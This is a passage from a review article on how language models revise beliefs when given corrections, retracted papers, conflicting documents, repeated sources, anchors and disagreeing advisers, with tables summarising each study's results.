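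The scenarios also can't show whether a model overreacts, because the old information is out of date in all of them. A model that treated every old memory as outdated would score well on them but badly on Park and colleagues' cases where the answer should stay the same. CUPMEM's high scores therefore don't show how often it would discard memories that are still accurate.

### Retracted papers and corrected texts

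A model may never have learned that a scientific paper was retracted. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a collection of papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. The collection didn't mention the retraction for 79% of the retracted papers in a checked sample.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B recognised 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 12%. Even when the models recognised a retraction, their explanations were often wrong. For papers that had not been retracted, only 28 of about 48,800 answers claimed a retraction.

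Across the three models, they answered "retracted" about 260 times as often for retracted papers as for the others. They answered "not retracted" almost as often for retracted papers as for the others, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.85, so that answer should barely reassure a reader. These ratios are rough, because the retracted papers had attracted unusual attention and the others came from eight journals of one publisher.

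Chatbots did somewhat better in 2025. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. The retracted paper was therefore the correct answer, but the chatbot should also have warned about the retraction. ChatGPT-4o did so in about half of its answers and Grok 3 in about a third. DeepSeek-V3 gave no warnings, but it almost never found the right paper and invented references in 82 answers.

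Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for research did so for none.

A model may also fail to mention a retraction when nobody asks about it. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable studies 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on how often they cite retracted work as support without a warning. Discussing a retracted paper neutrally would not count against a system.

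None of these tests shows how much a model would revise its answer if it knew about the retraction. Gracia came closer by testing five models on 59 corrections to European Union law. The models saw the original and corrected passages side by side and had to choose the one that applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is about chance. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it 99 to 100% of the time, and Mistral 7B chose it 65% of the time. So the larger models erred mostly because they lacked information about which version applied. Gracia, who co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool, acknowledges that the labels made the task easy.

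Recognising a correction may not end the original claim's influence. People often continue to reason from false information after an explicit retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes research suggesting that corrections work better when they replace the false explanation with another.

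Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, studied a related question in models that write articles from conflicting accounts. The models' earlier articles became sources for later ones in one condition and were replaced by outside texts in the other. By the fifth round, reusing the articles had raised the share of new articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points but lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.3 points.

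The false claims were disputed rather than retracted, and the regular source material contained three false accounts for every correct one. A model that mentioned the false claim may therefore have been reporting a dispute rather than reasoning from a claim it had rejected. Removing the false details from the earlier articles barely changed how often new articles repeated them, probably because the other sources still contained them.

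## Knowledge-conflict studies

Sometimes an earlier statement is explicitly withdrawn, but more often a model is given two contradictory statements with no indication of which to discard. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. A document may contradict what the model learned in training, or two documents may contradict each other. Researchers call both situations knowledge conflicts.

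### A document against the model's training

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer without the document shows its prior. In an early experiment, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a passage with a similar but incorrect one (*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, 2021). The models still strongly favored what they had learned in training, according to the summary in *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). Xie, Zhang and colleagues used coherent counter-evidence instead of a swapped answer (*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, 2023). Their models either followed the context readily or held firmly to what they had learned, depending on how the context was framed.

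A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test that contained only false documents. Wu and colleagues therefore also included questions that the model got wrong without a document and documents that gave the right answer. Their 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For each question, they took a document containing the answer and altered that answer by controlled amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving dates by up to a century, and replacing names with similar, invented or absurd ones.

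In one example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted the figure in a document when that figure was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Across the whole set, the further the document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. Adoption also fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and subject, for every 10-point increase in the model's confidence in its own answer, measured from token probabilities. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule requires, because a dose ten times the usual one is more likely to be a misprint than a dose near the usual one, and a confident reader needs stronger evidence to change their mind.

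The models differed mainly in how often they accepted false documents. The middle column of the table covers questions the model had answered correctly by itself, and the last column covers questions where only the document was right.

| Model | Adopted a wrong answer from the document | Adopted a right answer from the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
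| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted right answers equally often, but Claude Opus accepted wrong answers only half as often. It was therefore better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, not just less likely to accept answers in general.

The models could have made better use of their own confidence. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that chooses between the model's answer with the document and its answer without it. The rule measures the model's confidence in each answer relative to its usual confidence in that situation, then keeps the answer with the higher relative confidence. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Switching back at random to the answer without the document, often enough to wrongly keep that answer at the same rate as the rule did, gave only 57.5%. The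 benefit therefore came from the information in the model's confidence, not just from trusting documents less.

The standard prompt told the models to use the retrieved text, so a model that repeated a wrong dose may have been following instructions rather than trusting the text. When the prompt invited GPT-4 to use its own judgment, it followed the documents less, and its confidence had more effect on whether it followed them.

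### How much of the old belief survives

*ClashEval* shows that a model's confidence affects its answer, but it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough. Kawada and Kellis (2026), at MIT, measured this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, running more than ten million trials with twelve open models in eight domains, ranging from arithmetic to genetics. They recorded the probability that a model gave to various answers, then added a message proposing one of them, either as a user's statement or as the output of a tool such as a calculator. They then recorded the probabilities again and described the change with a single law.

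final probability ∝ (prior probability)^(prior weight) × boost

The boost applies only to the proposed answer. The ∝ sign means the results must still be rescaled to sum to 1. For any two answers, the law is the two-weight formula with the boost replacing the weighted likelihood ratio.

Kawada and Kellis estimated how much weight models give their earlier beliefs. They proposed several wrong answers to the same problem, some of which the model had found more plausible than others, and measured the slope of the final log odds against the prior log odds. This slope, the prior weight, is 1 under Bayes' rule. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 for arithmetic in all nine models they tested, and between 0.13 and 0.69 across 51 combinations of model and domain, including word problems, logic puzzles and physics. All these models therefore gave their earlier beliefs too little weight.

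Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to an answer, which is odds of 9 to 1. A prior weight of 0.4 reduces those odds to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, which is a probability of 71%. Contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 then lowers the probability to 38%, so the model abandons the answer. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence would lower the probability from 90% to only 69%, and the model should have kept its answer.

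The weight also depended on who proposed the answer. The table shows the same example with separate estimates for user statements and tool outputs, assuming the evidence is equally strong in both.

| Model | Prior weight, user | Prior weight, tool | Belief after user's statement | Belief after tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 62% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 49% | 39% |
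| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 40% | 34% |
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 69% | 69% |

When a tool proposed the answer, Gemma 4 E4B in effect discarded its own belief. A tool's output also boosted the proposed answer more than a user's statement did. In all nine models, a user who wrote "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than one who wrote "I believe the answer is", even though anyone can type either phrase. The name of the tool made little difference.

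A prior weight below 1 could in principle be reasonable, especially when the evidence comes from a user. People often make the same tempting mistakes, so a tempting wrong answer from a user is weaker evidence than a strange one. A model that allowed for this would give a smaller boost to answers it already found plausible, which would make its prior weight seem too low. This explanation fits calculators less well because they don't make human mistakes, yet the weights were lower for tools than for users in all nine models.

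The study can't show whether the models gave the new evidence too much weight, because the prompts didn't say how reliable the user or tool was, so there is no correct boost to compare with. The boosts in arithmetic were by a factor of about 1,000 or more, but an exact number can be very strong evidence. If a source is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 values, it is 1,000 times as likely to report 137 when the answer is 137 as when the answer is any other particular number.

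These large boosts contrast with the weak responses that Imran and colleagues found to evidence such as a taste for "social observers". That evidence only hinted at a conclusion, whereas these messages stated an answer. Models may respond much more strongly to a stated answer than to facts from which they must infer one. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) found that, in three small models, making a model copy from the prompt took a much smaller change to its internal state than making it return to what it had learned.

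### Errors the model was already inclined to make

The law predicts that a wrong answer is more persuasive if the model already assigned it a higher probability. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. Suppose a model initially gives 60% to 137, 30% to 127 and 1% to 138. A calculator then reports one of the wrong answers, which receives a boost of 10. The table shows the odds of the reported answer against the correct one.

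| Calculator's report | Odds before | Odds after, prior weight 0.4 | Odds after, prior weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 2 | 13 | 20 |
| 138 | 1/30 | 2.6 | 1/3 |

With either weight, 137 ends up well ahead of 127 because the model already leaned towards it. The updating is not at fault, since Bayes' rule gives the prior even more influence. The low weight causes an error when the report is 138. The model with a weight of 0.4 adopts that answer, although under Bayes' rule it would remain the least likely of the three.

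To test the prediction, Kawada and Kellis sampled 48 answers to each arithmetic problem and found each model's most common mistake. They proposed either this mistake or another wrong answer about equally far from the truth. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters adopted their own most common mistakes 99% of the time and the others about 65% of the time. Prior probabilities didn't explain the whole difference. In models that didn't accept almost every proposed answer, the odds of adopting the most common mistake were about two to four times what its prior probability would predict.

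A model that treats a source's agreement as independent confirmation can become more confident in its own error. This risk is greater when the source shares the model's weaknesses, as another language model trained on similar text might. If both would make the same mistake, their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right.

The effect of a wrong suggestion also depended on how well the model could solve the problem alone. On problems that models almost never solved, a wrong answer close to the truth raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they could usually solve, the same kind of suggestion lowered that share, in one case from 76% to 22%. A wrong suggestion can mislead a perfect reasoner too. But in five of the nine models, even correct suggestions lowered accuracy at some levels of difficulty, which should not happen to a Bayesian who considers the source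 at all informative.

### Answers that fail the model's own check

A model can often check a proposed answer before adopting it, and a failed check is strong evidence against the answer. Kawada and Kellis tested whether this evidence had any effect, using logic puzzles whose solutions must satisfy every condition in a list. For example, the condition "A is true, B is true or C is false" fails when A and B are false and C is true. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, even when finding one is very hard.

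In one set of trials, the models judged whether a proposed solution to a puzzle was valid. In another, they were asked to solve the puzzle after seeing the same proposal. When they could write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected 90 to 100% of the invalid solutions. But when asked to solve the puzzles, all twelve adopted 93 to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3 32B adopted every invalid solution, even though it had rejected all of them when judging.

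These trials contained only invalid solutions, so the high rejection rates don't prove that the models checked well. But in a separate test on individual conditions, eleven models did better than chance and some were perfect, so at least some models could do the check.

Checking and solving took place in separate trials, so the solver never saw the checker's rejection. The adoption rates therefore don't show that a model ignored a rejection it had seen. The solver may not have checked, and it had no solution of its own to compare, so if it trusted the source, it would have had little reason to refuse.

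Results from physics and molecular biology support this explanation. In the 18 combinations of model and task where the checks were informative, models adopted 42 to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected when asked to check them. They could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33. Gemma 4 31B was an exception. On circuits and reading frames (stretches of genetic sequence), it adopted wrong answers in 93% of trials when it had to answer briefly. When it could write out its working, it adopted them in 45% of the trials with the least working and 21% of those with the most. Across all the models, correctly rejecting a wrong answer measurably reduced adoption in only one of the five types of task, in which the model could check a DNA sequence letter by letter.

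This resembles the gap Sadhu and colleagues found in GPT-5 mini, which could identify evidence as weakening a hypothesis but still gave the wrong revised answer. In both studies, a model's success at judging the evidence did not reliably predict its answer to the main question.

### Conflicts between documents

When two documents contradict each other, the right belief depends on how reliable each one is and whether they are independent. Without this information, the two should roughly cancel out, leaving the model with its prior.

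In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced ConflictQA, a benchmark of such conflicts. They paired passages of text with facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City", and made either the text or the triples false. They warned the models in the prompt that the evidence might be inconsistent but did not indicate which source was better. The table shows how often five of the twelve models gave exactly the right answers on questions where either source alone was enough to answer them.

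| Model | No conflict | False triples | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 32% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 38% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 30% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 33% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 8% | 52% |

False triples reduced accuracy more than false text, so the models seemed to give more weight to the short, explicit statements. Asking them to reason step by step improved accuracy with false triples in eleven of the twelve models. With false text, it helped some models and harmed others. In one example, where the text falsely placed Nixon's death in Los Angeles, GPT-4o rated the text as more reliable, citing its "detailed context", although most of the detail was about the city. The format and length of a source could therefore decide the outcome, though neither is good evidence that the source is right.

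The drops in accuracy exaggerate the problem, though. In the same example, GPT-4o answered "Los Angeles, New York City" when it did not reason step by step. That is a sensible response to two equally credible sources, but exact-match scoring counts it as wrong. A more lenient score, which gives 67% for listing both answers when only one is right, fell less. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 90% without a conflict to 47% with false triples and 68% with false text.

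The prompt also didn't contain the information needed to choose correctly, so a model could know which source to trust only if it remembered where Nixon died. The benchmark therefore also tests what the model learned in training, and a wrong answer may mean the model didn't know the fact rather than that it misjudged the evidence.

### Sources and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did tell the models where the information came from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, they gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. The subjects and sources were fictional, so the models couldn't rely on knowledge from training. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer.

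Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. These preferences suggest that the models used the source as a clue to the strength of the evidence, but there is no standard for how much more weight an invented agency should get than an invented newspaper.

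Repetition allows a stricter test. Suppose a government source has a likelihood ratio of 3 for one value, and a social media user has a ratio of 2 for the other. A model that starts at 50% should then assign the user's value a probability of 40%. Seeing the same post again should leave it at 40%, because a copy adds no evidence and so has a ratio of 1. A second user who reached the same value independently should raise it to 57%.

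Schuster and colleagues compared three ways of strengthening the social media side against a government source.

| Support for the social media value | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points |
| One table, naming two users | 6 points |

Repeating one user's table made every model prefer the social media value to the government's, and had almost as much effect as adding a second user with another copy. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect, even though it gave the model the same information as two separate copies. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text rather than the number of sources.

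Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it. The models had to choose an answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do after reasoning. In a version without repetition that offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models gave that option a low probability, whether or not the prompt named the sources.

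*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a similar effect with real web pages. The study used 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. Four models were given up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. Different documents changed the answer in 63 to 68% of cases, and paraphrases in 70 to 77%.

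This doesn't mean that a paraphrase is stronger evidence than a new document. When different documents changed the answer, they did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 for paraphrases. The models that labelled the different documents also rated three quarters of them as weak, and one sample document was just a bibliography entry. The clearer sign of a repetition effect is that paraphrases often changed the answer only at the second copy or later, when the model had received no new information.

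The effect was weaker when the model started with one document on each side. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, although smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases. Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed. It was right on 26% of the questions, compared with roughly 11% for guessing among about nine documents, so it had only a limited ability to report which evidence had influenced it.

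Kawada and Kellis found the opposite in arithmetic, where models largely discounted an identical second message from a tool. One possible reason is that the first message had already boosted the proposed answer so much. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the two sides were more evenly matched, and the copies competed with a document for the other side. A repeated calculation may also be easier to identify as the same evidence than a reworded article. No experiment has yet varied these conditions together, so it isn't clear when models discount a message that adds no new evidence.

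### Dates and stated reliability

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) compared several cues in a single task. They asked seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters whether the next value of an invented minute-by-minute risk score would be above 0.5. The prompt contained a series of 16 readings and a written summary that pointed to the opposite answer. When the prompt contained only the correct source, the models were almost always right.

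When nothing else distinguished the sources, the Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama 3 and Mistral leaned towards the text, and Gemma 2 was the most balanced. When the researchers made one source more recent or marked one as unreliable, the models followed the dates more consistently than the signs of reliability. Gracia's results on legal corrections also suggest that models use dates well, since most models almost always chose the current passage when it carried a date and a label.

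The risk score in this task drifts, so a later reading is better evidence about the next value. But the newer source was always right by design, so the experiment can't show whether a model would give too much weight to a slightly newer, much less reliable source.

The reliability test is also hard to interpret because the researchers signaled unreliable text and unreliable numbers differently. When the text was based on incomplete or corrupted observations, the researchers said so in the prompt. For the numbers, they only replaced about half of the readings with missing values. The remaining readings still pointed to one answer, and nothing suggested that they were wrong. A model that relied on them might be reasoning well, but it would count as having ignored the reliability cue. Dates may therefore have had more influence than reliability partly because the reliability cue was weak.

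False forecasts misled the models most. In this version, the prompt gave the observations and a contradictory forecast from an outside tool, and stated that the tool had used the same observations, so the forecast wasn't independent evidence. Several Qwen3 and Gemma models still followed the forecast almost every time when it came after the observations, although they could predict correctly from the observations alone. Llama 3 and Mistral were much less affected. As in the arithmetic experiments, a tool's output could override a belief the model already had good evidence for.

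### Which answer wins and how far a belief should move

Most of these researchers recorded which answer the model gave, or how much a cue shifted its preference, but neither measure shows whether the model changed its belief too much. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its own answer and reads a document that gives the only other possible answer. If such documents are right 95% of the time, the model's confidence in its own answer should fall to 17%, and it should switch. If they are right 70% of the time, its confidence should fall only to 63%, and it should keep its answer. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o adopted the answers in false documents 61% of the time, which could reflect excessive trust, or reasonable trust in documents that are usually right outside the experiment.

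Neither *ClashEval* nor the studies of conflicting documents told the models how often a source was right. Wu and colleagues point out that their documents contained errors far more often than real ones would. A model that weighted the documents as if they were ordinary would therefore appear to rely on them too much, and one that weighted them as if most were false would score better without being better at updating.

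Two measurements have a correct value that doesn't depend on the source's reliability. An exact copy of a message should have no effect, however reliable its author is, and the prior weight should be 1 for any source whose errors are unrelated to the model's own. By these standards, the models that Schuster and colleagues tested overreacted to repetition, and those that Kawada and Kellis tested gave their earlier beliefs too little weight. Both results come mostly from open models that answered with little or no reasoning. Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors in the coin and protein tasks, but those prompts supplied the numbers. When Naphade asked models to reason about web documents, their average belief changed by less than one percentage point.

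## Anchoring on earlier numbers and earlier answers

A prompt can also contain numbers and answers that are not evidence, such as a random number or the model's own earlier guess. When these influence a later judgment, psychologists call it anchoring.

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. The wheel is just as likely to stop at 65 whatever the true percentage is, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not affect the estimate. An estimate of 65% from someone who had looked into the question would be evidence, so people would be right to move towards it, and they would be biased only if they moved further than the evidence justified.

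Researchers often measure the pull with an anchor index.

anchor index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, the estimates were 20 apart and the anchors 55 apart, so the index was 20/55, or 0.36.

### Random numbers and leading comparisons

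Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of the questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number (for instance, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then asked for the answer itself. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question like how much a pelican weighs.

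They asked each version 100 times. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For the random numbers, the answer had to change significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Anchor index, comparisons | Anchored by comparisons | Anchored by random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
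| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

People usually have an index of 0.4 to 0.6 in such experiments. Across both kinds of question, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61%. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, but GPT-4o's was only slightly higher. Comparisons anchored DeepSeek R1 on 19 questions and GPT-4o on 22, while random numbers anchored DeepSeek R1 slightly more often than they anchored GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues didn't test any model both with and without reasoning, so size or training could explain the reasoning models' lower shares.

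Answers to the comparison questions can reflect reasonable inference as well as bias. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords probably chose a plausible number, so a model that doesn't know the answer can reasonably move towards it. A random number from a slot machine gives no such clue, but for those numbers the researchers measured only how much the answer changed, not whether it moved towards the number. Some of the change they counted may therefore be general instability.

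When Huang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to think carefully, the share of anchored questions rose by two or three percentage points. When they had each model set out a standard for its answer before answering, Llama's share fell from 35% to 25%, while Qwen's stayed at about 40%.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) mainly studies which parts of a network carry the anchoring effect, but it also uses a better control. Four models answered 100 estimation questions with nine answer options each, and each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that included a number. The control version replaced the number with a string of Xs, so the extra sentence alone couldn't explain a difference between the two versions.

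In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a high number raised the average estimate by 20% of the range of options, and a low number lowered it by 14%. For a question with a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49, those shifts would be about seven days up or five days down. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's average estimate shifted by only 2% and 6%.

The anchors mark the ends of the range, so adding the two shifts gives a rough anchor index of 0.34 for Qwen and 0.09 for Llama. The comparison questions of Huang and colleagues gave 0.46 and 0.39 for the same models. This suggests that much of Llama's apparent anchoring came from the comparison, which may carry some information, rather than from the mere presence of a number. However, the questions and answer formats also differed.

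The effect was also fairly small in a group of older models. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted the wheel experiment to other groups of countries and tested six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0 to 100% and took the average, rather than sampling answers. Between anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift was 7.17 percentage points, an index of 0.13, compared with 20 points in people. Other pairs of anchors, such as 35 and 90, mostly moved the estimates in the same direction.

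This doesn't mean that small models resist anchors better than people do, because the human figure comes from a single question. A model that is very uncertain about the answer may also spread its probability over many values, and the average can then stay near the middle even when one number has become much more likely.

### When the number might be evidence

Anchoring also depends on a model's confidence. In earlier work that Owusu and colleagues summarise, Owusu and Feldman found that models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Models should ignore a random number however confident they are, but we would expect this pattern if they mistook the number for evidence.

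Suppose a model's own estimate is 27 days, and it treats the slot machine's 49 as another estimate with a typical error of 20 days. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the two, weighted by one over each estimate's squared error. The result is about 28 days if the model's own typical error is 5 days, and 38 days if it is 20.

An experimenter can test whether a model tells the two cases apart by presenting the same number in both ways. Jhang (2026) does this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, with models that include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each anchor is the true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributes it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. The anchor index should be zero for the generator but can reasonably be higher for the reference source,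 unless the model already knows the answer. The difference between the two indices shows how far the model takes the source into account. Jhang mainly tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduces anchoring and other biases, and it did not do so consistently.

Without such a contrast, even a very large effect is hard to interpret. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed hints more consistently than GPT-3.5 did, which seems to contradict the finding that better models are harder to anchor. In one test, the hints were presented as facts, which gives a model that treats the prompt as reliable some reason to follow them. All three models usually moved their answers by more than half the difference between two hints, and sometimes by all of it. The newer models' shifts were not clearly larger than GPT-3.5's, but their answers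 varied less between attempts, which makes a shift easier to detect.

### When a model sees its own first answer

In a conversation, a model's earlier answers stay in the prompt, where they can act as anchors too. A model's own answer contains no new evidence about the question, because it came from knowledge the model still has. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, tested whether seeing the answer still affects the model. Researchers can test this because they can delete a model's answer from the prompt without leaving a trace, whereas people remember what they have said.

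The researchers asked questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to match how often the model was right. A second prompt then either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx", and asked for a final answer.

The second prompt also described another language model, the adviser, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100%. The adviser's answer matched the first answer, opposed it, or was hidden too. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

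When the adviser disagreed, the model's final answer differed from its first in 85.0% of cases if the first answer was hidden, but in only 39.2% if it was visible. Without advice, the model never changed a visible first answer. When the first answer was hidden, the model gave a different one in roughly 12% of cases because it was answering afresh. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the model received no new information.

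One possible explanation is that the model copies the visible answer without processing the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even, a task the model always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases and its own answer in 8.8%. If it had only been copying, it would have kept both equally often. But the task was very easy, and the model may still copy to some extent when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

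The researchers also tested whether the effect arises because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were there. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the final answer differed from the first in 17.2% of cases when the first was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, so showing the first answer still made a change less likely.

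The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. The final answer then differed from that answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Bayes' rule implies the opposite pattern, because another model's answer is at least weak evidence if that model does better than chance, while a model's own answer gives it no new information.

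### Too much weight on disagreement

A model that can see its first answer revises it too little, but Kumaran and colleagues also found cases of too much revision in the same experiment. They divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule requires for the adviser's stated accuracy. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the required amount when the adviser disagreed and 1.1 times when it agreed.

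As in the earlier example of a contradictory document, a model that is 80% confident should fall to 63% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, and it should keep its answer. If the drop were 2.58 times as large, confidence would fall to about 37% and the answer would change. This ratio is an average and can't hold in every case, because with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, it would take confidence below zero.

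The most telling cases are those in which the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%. With two options, this is no better than a coin toss, as the prompt stated, so the advice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to switch. But when Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, it usually gave the adviser's answer unless its initial confidence had been above 77%.

More generally, a Bayesian choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its confidence in its own answer. The table compares this rule with the confidence below which the model switched more than half the time.

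| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Bayes' rule: switch below | Gemma 3 12B: usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model switched as if its advisers were right 77%, 92% and 96% of the time. The prompt said that the adviser had been trained on the same data, which might have given the model a reason to think its advisers were more accurate than stated. If so, an adviser's agreement should also have raised the model's confidence by much more than the stated accuracy warrants, and it hardly did.

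Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is hypersensitive to contradiction in particular, but the two-weight formula suggests that a model could treat agreement and disagreement alike and still produce ratios close to 2.58 and 1.1. With a prior weight of 0.65 and an evidence weight of 1.7, a model that starts at 80% falls to 37% when the 70% adviser disagrees and rises to 91% when it agrees. Bayes' rule gives 63% and 90%.

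The prior weight would be in the range that Kawada and Kellis measured when a message proposed an answer. But a low prior weight should also reduce confidence when there is no advice, and in Gemma 3 12B it did not. So the model would have to give its prior less weight only when another answer appears in the prompt.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, usually on 500 questions per condition. The ratios in the table are for cases where the first answer was hidden. The last column covers cases where the first answer was visible and the adviser disagreed with it. It shows the average gap between the model's final confidence in that answer and the Bayesian figure.

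| Model | Changed, hidden | Changed, visible | Ratio, disagreement | Ratio, agreement | Error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 | −25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – | – |

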